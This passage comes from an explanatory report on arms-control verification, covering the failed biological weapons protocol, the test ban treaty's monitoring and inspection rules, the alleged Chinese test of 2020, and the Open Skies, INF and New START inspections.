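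The third objection concerned biodefence, or protecting people against germ weapons. The United States had the largest programme that any negotiating state had described. Declaring all of it would show enemies which attacks the country could not stop, while exemptions would let cheating states hide weapons work. In September 2001 journalists revealed that American agencies had secretly tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small germ production plant from equipment available on the open market. The government called this defensive research, but foreign inspectors might well have taken it for a weapons programme.

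According to Mahley, even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not have produced useful, accurate or complete information. If so, biology is a harder problem than the one Coe and Vaynman describe, in which enough openness would always catch a cheat. In the worked example, the chance of detecting a failed attempt has to reach 0.57 even when openness carries no security risk. If the most thorough biological inspections could raise that chance only to 0.4, no deal would be possible even if the inspectors learned no secrets.

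### How biology differs from chemistry

Mahley attributed much of the problem to using the chemical convention as a model. The main ingredients of chemical weapons are poisonous and corrosive, so making them requires distinctive equipment, and it is economical to do so in a limited number of plants. A state's failure to declare such a plant is therefore suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any sizable biological site could be turned to weapons work.

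Small quantities also matter more for biological weapons than for chemical ones. The chemical convention can ignore small producers of most chemicals because a military arsenal takes a lot of material. Germs multiply, so a state can destroy all but one vial before a visit and regrow its stock later. Test results are harder to interpret as well. Factories do not make sarin by accident, but a test could detect anthrax because it occurs naturally in the soil of many countries or because a vaccine maker keeps it for legitimate reasons.

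Mahley overstated one part of the contrast when he said that inspectors under the chemical convention visited every relevant plant regularly and repeatedly. They reach only a small share of industrial sites each year. Both systems relied on sampling, but the list of sites to sample from is fairly complete for large chemical plants and would have been full of gaps for biology.

### The replies to Washington

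Mahley acknowledged that other governments had studied the draft and thought it good enough despite its flaws. European Union governments had backed Tóth's text as a basis for finishing the talks. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, by the British academics Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), called the American decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. The Arms Control Association had argued beforehand that rejection would harm American security, and noted that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had recently counted 13 countries seeking biological weapons. At a congressional hearing two weeks before the decision, the former ambassador James Leonard conceded that the protocol was clearly imperfect but said it would still make the United States safer, according to USINFO (2001).

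Mahley asked whether visits would uncover a weapons programme, while supporters asked whether a government would find it harder to run one if it had to file declarations, keep its story consistent and prepare for visitors. They also asked whether the world would be better off with a right to investigate an outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk. By the supporters' standard, a modest protocol could be worth having. But a weak system may also lead governments to trust a clean report that is little evidence of compliance, and Mahley's point about false accusations applies even if all members are honest.

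Negotiators had weakened the draft to win over reluctant states, and some of the limits came from the United States, which later rejected the text as too weak. Mahley said that the biodefence provisions included several elements the United States had demanded, and that other American conditions, needed to get the protocol through the Senate, could in theory allow abuse. China, Iran, Pakistan and Libya also criticised the text, while Brazil, Chile and South Africa welcomed it.

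Some critics of the protocol think the talks would have failed even without the American rejection, because several governments were holding out for concessions that had little to do with inspection. In the final week, one delegation called for removing every reference to commercial secrets, and there was also a demand to abolish separate export controls once the protocol took effect. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the negotiations broke down that summer. No legislature voted on the protocol, so it does not appear in any study of ratification.

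### The working group set up in 2022

The members did not seriously return to verification for 21 years. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention, gave it 60 days of meetings over four years, and included compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations broadly support the group's draft report, but that Iran and Russia have raised objections.

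The group's main proposal on verification is that the members' next big conference, due in 2027, should set up another working group on the subject. The current group is not drafting inspection rules, and delegations have disagreed even about what the new one may consider. In February 2026 the United States wanted to limit verification to the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction, while others wanted to include the article on sharing technology for peaceful purposes. Delegations also disagreed about whether every measure must be legally binding.

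By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). No government has to stand by any paragraph unless every government accepts the whole text. The five remaining negotiating days were scheduled for 7–11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could implode if those talks failed. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as a deeply contested issue. These controls were also deeply contested in 2001.

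### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of American opposition. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged governments to use the opportunity rather than scrutinize the details.

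The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), written by a specialist who has followed the convention's meetings for 29 years, found no published plan behind the speech. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said it might eventually support verification measures too, but he did not mention it in his closing call for effective verification. The officials avoided questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep other countries' trust in it.

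The uses DiNanno listed would reveal less than a visit, since software can search publications and trade records without anyone entering a laboratory. They might help with the problem Mahley described, of choosing a few sites out of thousands. But a suspicious pattern of purchases would not show whether a laboratory was making a vaccine or a weapon. Someone would still have to visit, under rules that the members have never agreed on. A state would also have to trust whoever built and trained the system, much as Iraq would have had to trust UNSCOM.

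The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the December 2025 session. CBW Events' accounts of the February and August 2026 sessions describe American positions on the scope and legal status of verification, but mention no American text on an AI system. In August the American delegation was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding".

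## Remote sensors and on-site inspection under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

Diplomats in Geneva finished negotiating a ban on all nuclear explosions while experts there were discussing visits to biological laboratories. The UN General Assembly adopted the ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, on 10 September 1996. The treaty relies on a worldwide network of sensors, which already works, and on inspections of suspected test sites, which states cannot request until the treaty enters into force. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the treaty's organisation in Vienna (CTBTO, 2026).

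### The monitoring network

The International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when it is complete, and 307 of them (91 percent) had passed certification by July 2026.

| Technology | Planned facilities | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations | Shaking of the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low sounds in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound waves in the oceans |
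| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

Seismic stations matter most for underground tests. An explosion or an earthquake sends out fast pressure waves and slower shear waves, and the delay between them gives the distance to the source. If pressure waves travel at 8 kilometres per second and shear waves at 4.5, they arrive 70 seconds apart at a station 720 kilometres away. A cluster of instruments can also show which direction the waves came from. Analysts in Vienna combine the arrival times from several stations to find the place, the time and, less precisely, the depth. They can rule out an explosion if the source is much deeper than anyone can drill.

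Explosions and earthquakes also produce different mixtures of waves. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces mostly pressure waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. According to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian earthquake and tsunami group, machine learning has greatly improved how accurately seismologists tell the two apart.

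Seismic waves cannot establish that an explosion was nuclear, because a large chemical blast produces similar waves. The best remote evidence is radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of the ground and drift for thousands of kilometres. But the gas may not leak at all, or the wind may carry it away from the monitoring stations.

North Korea's six declared nuclear tests are the main real trial of the network, which detected all of them. The organisation measured them at magnitudes from 4.1 in October 2006 to 6.1 in September 2017. A station in northern Canada picked up xenon matching the first test about two weeks later. Stations found none after the 2009 test, and a Japanese station found some almost two months after the 2013 test. North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts no stations, so these detections show that a state cannot escape this kind of monitoring by staying out.

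### What the sensors can miss

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but the network can reliably identify only those of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. This is better than the 1,000 tonnes its designers had aimed for. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that the limit would probably fall further but that the sensors would never detect explosions with yields close to zero.

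A cheating state could also muffle a larger explosion. Seismologists often relate magnitude to yield with a rule based on Soviet tests in Kazakhstan:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. By this rule, a 500-tonne explosion packed tightly into hard rock has a magnitude of about 4.2. If the device goes off inside a large underground chamber, the air in the chamber absorbs much of the shock. This method is called decoupling. In 1966 the United States set off 380 tonnes in a salt cavity left by an earlier test, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. A signal 70 times weaker lowers the magnitude by 1.85, so the 500-tonne explosion would register at only about 2.4. Many small earthquakes and mining blasts are stronger.

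Muffling a test carries its own risks for the cheating state. A chamber for a 1,000-tonne explosion would need to be at least 40 metres across, so workers would have to remove more than 30,000 cubic metres of rock without satellites detecting the work. Xenon might still leak. The state would also have to trust that the device would not exceed its planned yield.

### Why states accept the sensors

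A monitoring station reveals little about its host. The host owns and staffs the station, so it needs no regular visits from foreign technicians, unlike the stations that the United States proposed in 1963. The organisation pays most of the cost, and the data go to every signatory. A small country therefore receives information that it could not gather itself, which also helps it monitor earthquakes and tsunamis.

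Hosting a station poses little risk to a state's security because stations elsewhere can usually detect a large test anyway. The network is already running, though the treaty is not yet in force. According to Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), which reproduces the text, the verification system must be ready on the day the treaty enters into force, so a preparatory commission had to build it in advance.

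States' acceptance of the monitoring stations has still been uneven. India withdrew its planned stations during the negotiations, and China's first station passed certification about 20 years after China signed the treaty. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radioactivity, and several Russian radionuclide stations then stopped sending data. Russian officials said that sending data was voluntary. Data from these stations, which were meant to detect nuclear tests, may have risked revealing something about a secret weapon. If so, even remote sensors can create the transparency–security tradeoff.

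Funding is another weak point. The European Union is worried about a budget with no growth in cash terms and has urged countries to pay their overdue contributions, according to *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

### How an on-site inspection would work

When the sensor data are inconclusive, any member could request an inspection of any other, in which a team would search the area. The treaty sets no yearly quota like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev disagreed over. The request would go to an Executive Council of 51 members.

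| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 6 hours of the request | The accused state learns of it |
| Within 72 hours of being asked | The accused state gives its explanation |
| Within 96 hours of the request | The Council votes |
| Within 6 days of the request | The team reaches the country, with at least 24 hours' notice |
| Within 25 days of approval | The team sends a progress report |
| After 60 days | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

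The search area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, as Summers and Bramnik note in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*. This is twice the area in Stelle's 1963 proposal. Inspectors would start with the least intrusive methods, such as flying over the area and measuring radioactivity. They could then take soil and gas samples, listen for aftershocks and look for underground cavities. At least 26 Council members would have to approve drilling into a suspected explosion site.

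On-site inspections need to start quickly because much of the evidence disappears. Inspectors would look for gases such as xenon-133, which has a half-life of a little over five days, and argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days. Aftershocks also die away.

The host may protect national security and withhold confidential information that has nothing to do with the inspection. It can close off sensitive places of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, which is 5 percent of the largest permitted search area. It must then try to show its innocence by other means. Managed access here is narrower than in Stelle's plan. It also exposes less than a factory visit would, because inspectors would look for traces of an explosion and have little reason to examine how the host builds its weapons.

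### The dispute over votes and spying

An inspection can begin only if at least 30 Council members vote for it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. This is a green light rule, unlike the chemical convention's red light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. An accuser under the test ban treaty would therefore need to win over states that would prefer to abstain. North America and Western Europe together have 10 seats and Eastern Europe has seven, so an American request would need 13 votes from other regions even if all 17 supported it.

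The 30 votes required to approve an inspection were a compromise. The United States wanted inspections to be easy to start. China feared that rivals would abuse them and insisted on approval by two thirds of the Council, or 34 votes. The June 1996 draft required a simple majority of 26, and American and Chinese negotiators settled on 30 that August. After the inspection team submits its progress report, the inspection continues unless 26 members vote to stop it.

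Negotiators also disagreed about what evidence a state could use to request an inspection. The United States wanted to use its satellites and other national sensors. China, India and Pakistan worried that this would favor the countries with the best intelligence services and legitimize espionage. The final text allows technical information that a state has gathered in line with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. Reports from spies do not qualify, so a state that learned from an informant where a secret test took place would still need technical evidence, such as a seismic signal or a satellite photograph.

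These rules made inspections less threatening to China, which signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. They also let American opponents argue that the inspections were too weak.

### The 44 states that must ratify

The treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, had nuclear power or research reactors. The list was meant to include every country that might be able to build a bomb. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to give up testing for good while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test.

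Of the 44 states that must ratify the test ban before it takes effect, 35 have ratified and not withdrawn. Any one of the other nine can keep the treaty from taking effect, however many other states join. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, needed 65 ratifications from any states. It would still not be in force if it had required the same 44 states to ratify, because Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among them and are not parties to it.

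No inspection can take place until the test ban enters into force. States have no legal duty yet to admit a team, and the Council that would have to approve an inspection does not exist, because members can elect it only once the treaty is in force. For now, the organisation can only rehearse inspections. CTBTO (2025) announced a large exercise in Namibia for October and November 2026, after exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Floyd told Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russians, took part.

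### Whether intrusiveness explains the missing ratifications

The Korea Times lists the nine states. The table adds each state's main obstacle and how verification relates to it, judging by what governments have said and done.

| State | Status | Main obstacle | Complaint about verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Senate doubts about detection and about keeping weapons reliable without tests | Too weak |
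| China | Signed | Probably waiting for the United States | Wanted narrower inspections in 1996, but signed |
| Russia | Signed, withdrew its ratification | Wants parity with the United States | Not a stated reason |
| India | Not signed | No commitment by nuclear powers to disarm | Objected to foreign intelligence, but this was secondary |
| Pakistan | Not signed | Follows India | Much the same as India |
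| North Korea | Not signed | Its weapons programme | Not a stated reason |
| Israel | Signed | Regional security | Fears abusive inspections |
| Egypt | Signed | Israel's nuclear status | Not a stated reason |
| Iran | Signed | Conflict with Israel and the United States | Not the main stated reason |

The American case is the best documented. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, and Republican leaders held it back for two years before scheduling a vote at short notice. The treaty needed 67 votes, but on 13 October 1999 only 48 senators voted for it, with 51 against and one voting "present".

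Opponents argued that Russia or China could muffle small tests below the detection limit and gain an advantage over a United States that obeyed the ban. They also objected that an inspection would need 30 votes. Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would do little to help a country develop new weapons. The United States had also stopped testing in 1992, so by rejecting the treaty it would give up the right to inspect others without changing what its own laboratories were doing.

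Better detection might not have saved the treaty. Six former secretaries of defence opposed it mainly because they thought ageing warheads would eventually need testing. Perfect sensors would have given a senator who shared that view no reason to change sides. Party politics also played a part. Sixty-two senators had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but their leaders held it anyway. That foreign inspectors would see too much was at most a minor complaint, although they could have searched American test sites too.

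India's objections concerned the ban itself. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, argued that the treaty would let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals and improve them through computer simulations and laboratory experiments, while India gave up its option to test. India wanted the five powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. It also resented being on the list of 44, which it saw as an attempt to force it to join. Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes the five powers making deals with each other on the scope of the ban and on verification, which left other states trying to influence the preamble. India blocked agreement in Geneva, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, where 158 states voted for it and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

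China sought looser terms on several points. It wanted to keep the right to conduct nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation, but gave this up in return for a clause that lets members reconsider the question later. It has since said that it supports the treaty, but it has not ratified it. The inspection rules may still worry its military, but China signed the treaty after getting much of what it wanted, and its government does not publicly blame the rules for the delay. Most outside observers think China is waiting for the United States to ratify first.

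Russia is the clearest case of a state whose support for the treaty changed while the inspection rules stayed the same. It ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted equal footing with the United States. It kept its monitoring stations running, however, and the last of its 32 facilities was certified a month after the withdrawal. Floyd visited that facility in early 2026. Russia's continued work on the sensors suggests that it did not consider them a serious threat.

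Israel fits the intrusiveness explanation better than the other eight holdouts. Israel has linked ratification to the state of the verification system, its own treatment in the organisation's regional group and its neighbours' behaviour. Israeli officials have worried that a hostile state could use an accusation to send inspectors near its nuclear sites, and they have had similar worries about chemical weapons challenge inspections. But even if Israel had no such fear, Egypt, Iran and the nuclear powers among the holdouts would still not have ratified.

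In November 2026, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international monitoring could further delay the treaty's entry into force, according to the Iranian news agency ABNA's *Diamnya lembaga-lembaga internasional tentang agresi terhadap Iran mempertanyakan kredibilitas mereka* (2026). He did not claim that the test ban's sensors had helped the attackers, but the attacks could still make a government less willing to open sensitive places to foreigners.

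### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, speaking in Geneva, accused China of carrying out the kind of small, muffled test that worried the Senate in 1999. He said China had prepared tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" and had conducted one on 22 June 2020, using decoupling to hide it (*Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim*). Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test (CTBTO 2026).

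Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave more details on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nor test site, had recorded a seismic event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw said there was very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, and that it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

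Floyd then disclosed that the network had picked up "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". They were far below the 500-tonne limit, and he said the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence (CTBTO, 2026). His two statements are compatible because the sensors had recorded something too faint to classify as a possible nuclear test.

By the Kazakhstan rule, an unmuffled explosion of magnitude 2.75 has a yield of about 5 tonnes of TNT. If a chamber weakened the signal by a factor of 70, the yield could have been about 1,600 tonnes. The rule is unreliable for such small explosions, but the range shows how much the American claim depends on muffling. A 300-tonne test would register at 2.75 if a chamber weakened the signal by a factor of about 20, which is physically possible. The seismic reading cannot show that a chamber existed.

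*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the American think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive in the images for or against the allegation. Seismologist Ben Dando told the American broadcaster NPR that there was no strong conclusive evidence and that nobody could yet confirm or deny a test (Connecticut Public, 2026).

China called the charge groundless and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that DiNanno mentioned President Trump's announcement about American testing just before he made the allegation. The American government may therefore have had a political reason to publicise weak evidence, though that would not make the evidence false. It may also have unreleased intelligence.

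On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of muffled testing that China is accused of.

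If the treaty had been in force in June 2020, inspectors could have looked for radioactive traces, which seismic data cannot provide. But the accuser would have had to choose between the locations of the two events. The coordinates Floyd published for them are about 59 kilometres apart, an inspection area may not stretch more than 50 kilometres in any direction, and China would not have had to accept two inspections at once. If the treaty entered into force now, members still could not inspect the site over the 2020 events, because inspections are for investigating violations of the treaty and China was not yet bound by it in 2020.

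## Intrusive monitoring among few members: Open Skies, INF and New START

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which covered intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Utah. The Treaty on Open Skies of 1992 and New START of 2010 also let Americans and Russians examine each other's forces. All three treaties required states to show a rival something of military value. By February 2026, the INF Treaty and New START had ended, and the United States and Russia had both left Open Skies.

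### From Eisenhower's offer to the 1992 treaty

In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet government refused because it considered overflights a form of espionage and believed that the United States had more to gain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The second objection was reasonable, since Soviet officials could learn a great deal about American bases from newspapers and public maps, while the Soviet Union kept much of its own geography secret.

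President George H. W. Bush revived the Open Skies idea in 1989. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites that photographed each other's bases, so flights would reveal less new information. The United States, Canada and 22 European states signed the treaty in March 1992. It took effect only in January 2002, because every state with a large flight quota had to ratify it first, and Russia and Belarus did not do so until 2001. Before the United States left, the treaty's 34 members had made more than 1,500 flights (Davis, *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*).

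### How a flight worked

Each Open Skies member had to accept a fixed quota of flights a year and could not make more flights than its own quota. Any two members had equal rights to fly over each other. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together, and every other member had 12 or fewer. No state could use more than half of another's quota. Spain had to accept four flights, for example, so no single country could make more than two of them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. The United States could make at most 21 of the 42 flights over Russia and Belarus, which left flights for smaller countries.

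Suppose Germany wanted to photograph bases in western Russia. The *Treaty on Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) required it to give at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived. The team then had to submit a route at least 24 hours before take-off, and Russia had four hours to accept it or propose changes. Russia could ask for changes because of bad weather or a danger to the aircraft, but it could not put any part of its territory off limits. If the two sides still disagreed after eight hours, Germany could cancel without using up one of its allotted flights.

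Russian specialists could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before take-off, and at least two Russian monitors flew with the German crew. Russia could instead insist on supplying the aircraft, with German representatives on board. According to The Moscow Times' *What Is the Open Skies Treaty and Why Is U.S. Quitting*, Hamburg researchers Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt called this sharing of a cabin the treaty's unique feature. After landing, the two sides sealed the film together. One side kept the original and the other a duplicate, and any other member could request a copy.

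Several rules made it less costly to be observed.

| Rule | How it protected the observed state |
|---|---|
| Cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres | Observers could tell a tank from a truck, but could not study the tank's equipment closely |
| All sensors had to be commercially available to every member, and any member could help certify them | The host knew what each sensor could record |
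| Covers that only someone outside the aircraft could remove blocked the sensors before and after the agreed flight | The crew could not take extra pictures on the way in or out |
| The aircraft could not carry equipment for intercepting signals | Observers could not listen to military communications |
| The aircraft could not circle a point or cross its own path | Observers could not linger over one base |
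| The host received a copy of the images | The host knew exactly what its rival had learned |

Advance notice also protected the host by giving it time to suspend sensitive exercises (Congressional Research Service, 2017) and cover secret equipment (BITS, 2018). A state with something to hide could use the same time to conceal it. Open Skies did not limit weapons, so this mattered less than it would have in an arms treaty. Its members mainly wanted to know whether a neighbour was massing troops, and an army cannot hide thousands of vehicles in a day.

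### The quarrels over restricted areas

Open Skies flights had to stay at least 10 kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. From 2010 it used the rule to refuse flights along its border with them. Other members considered the regions part of Georgia, a treaty member, so in their view the rule did not apply. Georgia banned Russian flights over its territory in 2012.

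The members had to agree on each year's quotas by consensus, and the Georgian dispute eventually kept them from doing so for 2018. None of the members made regular flights that year, even though the treaty lets a state's old quotas carry over when members cannot agree on new ones.

Another dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily militarised Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometres, claiming that a Polish flight had endangered civil aircraft. The United States responded in 2017 by shortening Russian flights over Hawaii, home of its Pacific Fleet, and withdrawing overnight accommodation at two air bases. Russia then reduced the number of airfields that American aircraft could use. In 2019 it refused a joint American and Canadian flight over a military exercise, again citing safety.

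Davis doubts that the treaty makes clear who broke it. The State Department's public compliance reports from 2005 to 2017 expressed serious concerns but did not formally find Russia in violation. The 2018 report, the first written entirely under President Trump, formally found a violation. Russia had imposed its main restrictions years earlier, so the change of government in Washington probably influenced the finding. In February 2020 Russia allowed a 505-kilometre flight over Kaliningrad, perhaps to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty.

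### The American and Russian exits

On 21 May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia's restrictions had turned a treaty meant to build confidence into a source of distrust. He also said that Russia appeared to use the images to plan attacks on infrastructure in the United States and Europe. This second complaint was an example of the transparency–security tradeoff, though Russian satellites could photograph the same infrastructure.

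Better satellites are a weak explanation for the United States' departure from Open Skies. When it signed the treaty, most analysts already thought the flights would add little to what its satellites collected, according to the Congressional Research Service. It joined mainly for other reasons, such as helping its allies. Supporters of leaving argued that satellites had made the flights redundant, and commercial satellites could already show details of 25 centimetres, finer than the treaty's limit. But satellites follow fixed orbits, clouds block their cameras, and most members had few satellites or none.

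Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that a government could also show the images to allies or adversaries without revealing what its spy satellites could do. They consider information from the flights critical to the American response to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014.

European governments shared some of Washington's complaints but wanted to keep the treaty. Ten NATO members and two partner countries said they would continue to implement it. A group of retired European commanders and defence ministers warned that Russia could still photograph American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. King added in *Storm Clouds Gather Over Open Skies Treaty* that an American exit would remove one of the largest quotas and leave fewer flights for the others to share.

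Russia worried that NATO members would pass their images of Russia to the United States. It demanded written promises that treaty members would share images only with each other and would allow flights over American bases on their territory. Sixteen European states rejected the demands two days before Russia's deadline of 1 January 2021, and Russia left the treaty on 18 December 2021.

Joe Biden had supported the Open Skies Treaty as a presidential candidate, but his administration did not rejoin. It told allies that returning to the treaty while Russia was violating it could "send the wrong message". The US Air Force had also retired its treaty aircraft.

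The treaty remains in force for the other 32 members, 94 percent of the original number, most of which now belong to NATO. But they can no longer fly over Russia, the country most of them wanted to watch. The United States and Russia still blame each other, according to The Fulcrum, and critics of the American exit think diplomacy could have managed Russia's violations.

### Why Moscow accepted inspectors in 1987

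The INF Treaty went further than Open Skies by posting inspectors from the rival state on the ground. Soviet leaders had long resisted such access. According to Egel and Vaynman, they feared both the military risk and that openness to the West would make Soviet citizens doubt the authority of their own system.

The United States also proposed terms that Moscow seemed certain to refuse. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to ban the missiles completely. According to Perkovich's *No Losers*, Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle had persuaded Reagan to make the offer, partly to win support in Congress for new weapons. The United States had not yet deployed its own new missiles in Europe, so the Soviet Union would have given up hundreds of missiles while the United States gave up only planned ones. After American deployment began in 1983, Moscow had something to gain from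 a ban.

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. He wanted to cut military spending and allowed more open debate at home. In September 1986, his government agreed to inspections of military exercises in Europe, which host countries could not refuse. Egel and Vaynman believe Soviet leaders changed their position on inspections partly because they had come to think they needed less secrecy. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this means openness had fewer drawbacks for the Soviet Union than before.

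On 10 September 1987 Reagan met his advisers to discuss the unresolved questions in the INF negotiations, with verification at the top of the list. The advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been asking similar questions about Reagan, whose popularity had fallen after the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales. Vaynman thinks these doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible, which fits her wider argument about political upheaval.

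The Soviet Union was also violating an earlier treaty at the time by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and did not settle the matter until 1989, but the United States signed the INF Treaty anyway. The United States had its own worries about inspectors, and had dropped some of its demands for access once Moscow agreed to a complete ban. In February 1988, as officials discussed a possible next treaty, Secretary of State George Shultz told them they would have to balance the intrusiveness they required against its effect on American security.

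### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each country could inspect the other's declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and less often later. Each could also station up to 30 inspectors around the clock outside one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

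The Votkinsk plant had assembled the SS-20, a banned missile, and still made the SS-25, a permitted one with a longer range. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, so a watcher outside the plant could not tell which missile a sealed canister contained. The inspectors therefore measured vehicles as they left, scanned canisters large enough to hold an SS-20, and looked inside a few of those canisters each year. They could not enter the factory, so they learned little about how it made missiles. The complete ban simplified their work because a single SS-20 would have proved a violation, whereas a numerical limit would have required them to keep track of every missile.

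The monitoring at the plants ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, but Perkovich agrees that Russia deployed an illegal missile. American intelligence detected the missile, but inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed it even if they had stayed, because another manufacturer developed it.

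The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. It blamed the Russian missile, but the treaty also stopped it from matching China, which had never joined and had built many missiles in the banned range. Perkovich suggests Russia may also have felt the balance of forces had moved against it since 1987. Inspections had ended 18 years earlier, so neither government left because it found them too intrusive.

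### The inspections under New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, with up to ten inspections at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at places such as storage sites and repair facilities. The two countries exchanged detailed data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Every missile and bomber had a unique code that inspectors could compare with the data.

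Suppose Russia's data listed a missile with three warheads in a particular silo. American inspectors could visit the base at short notice and choose that silo. Russian staff would open the missile's front section but keep the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If they counted four, they would know Russia's figure was false. Inspectors could check only one or a few missiles per visit, but because they chose which ones, a government could not safely falsify any entry.

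The two countries carried out 328 inspections, close to the maximum the treaty allowed for that period, before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that his country could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. The suspension only made permanent a gap in inspections that had begun in 2020, although Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) dates their end to 2023. The suspension's more immediate effect was to stop the exchange of data. Both governments said they would still observe the numerical limits.

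### After the expiry of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept. He called the treaty a "bad deal" and wanted a new one that included China. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. Russia replied that Britain and France should then be included too.

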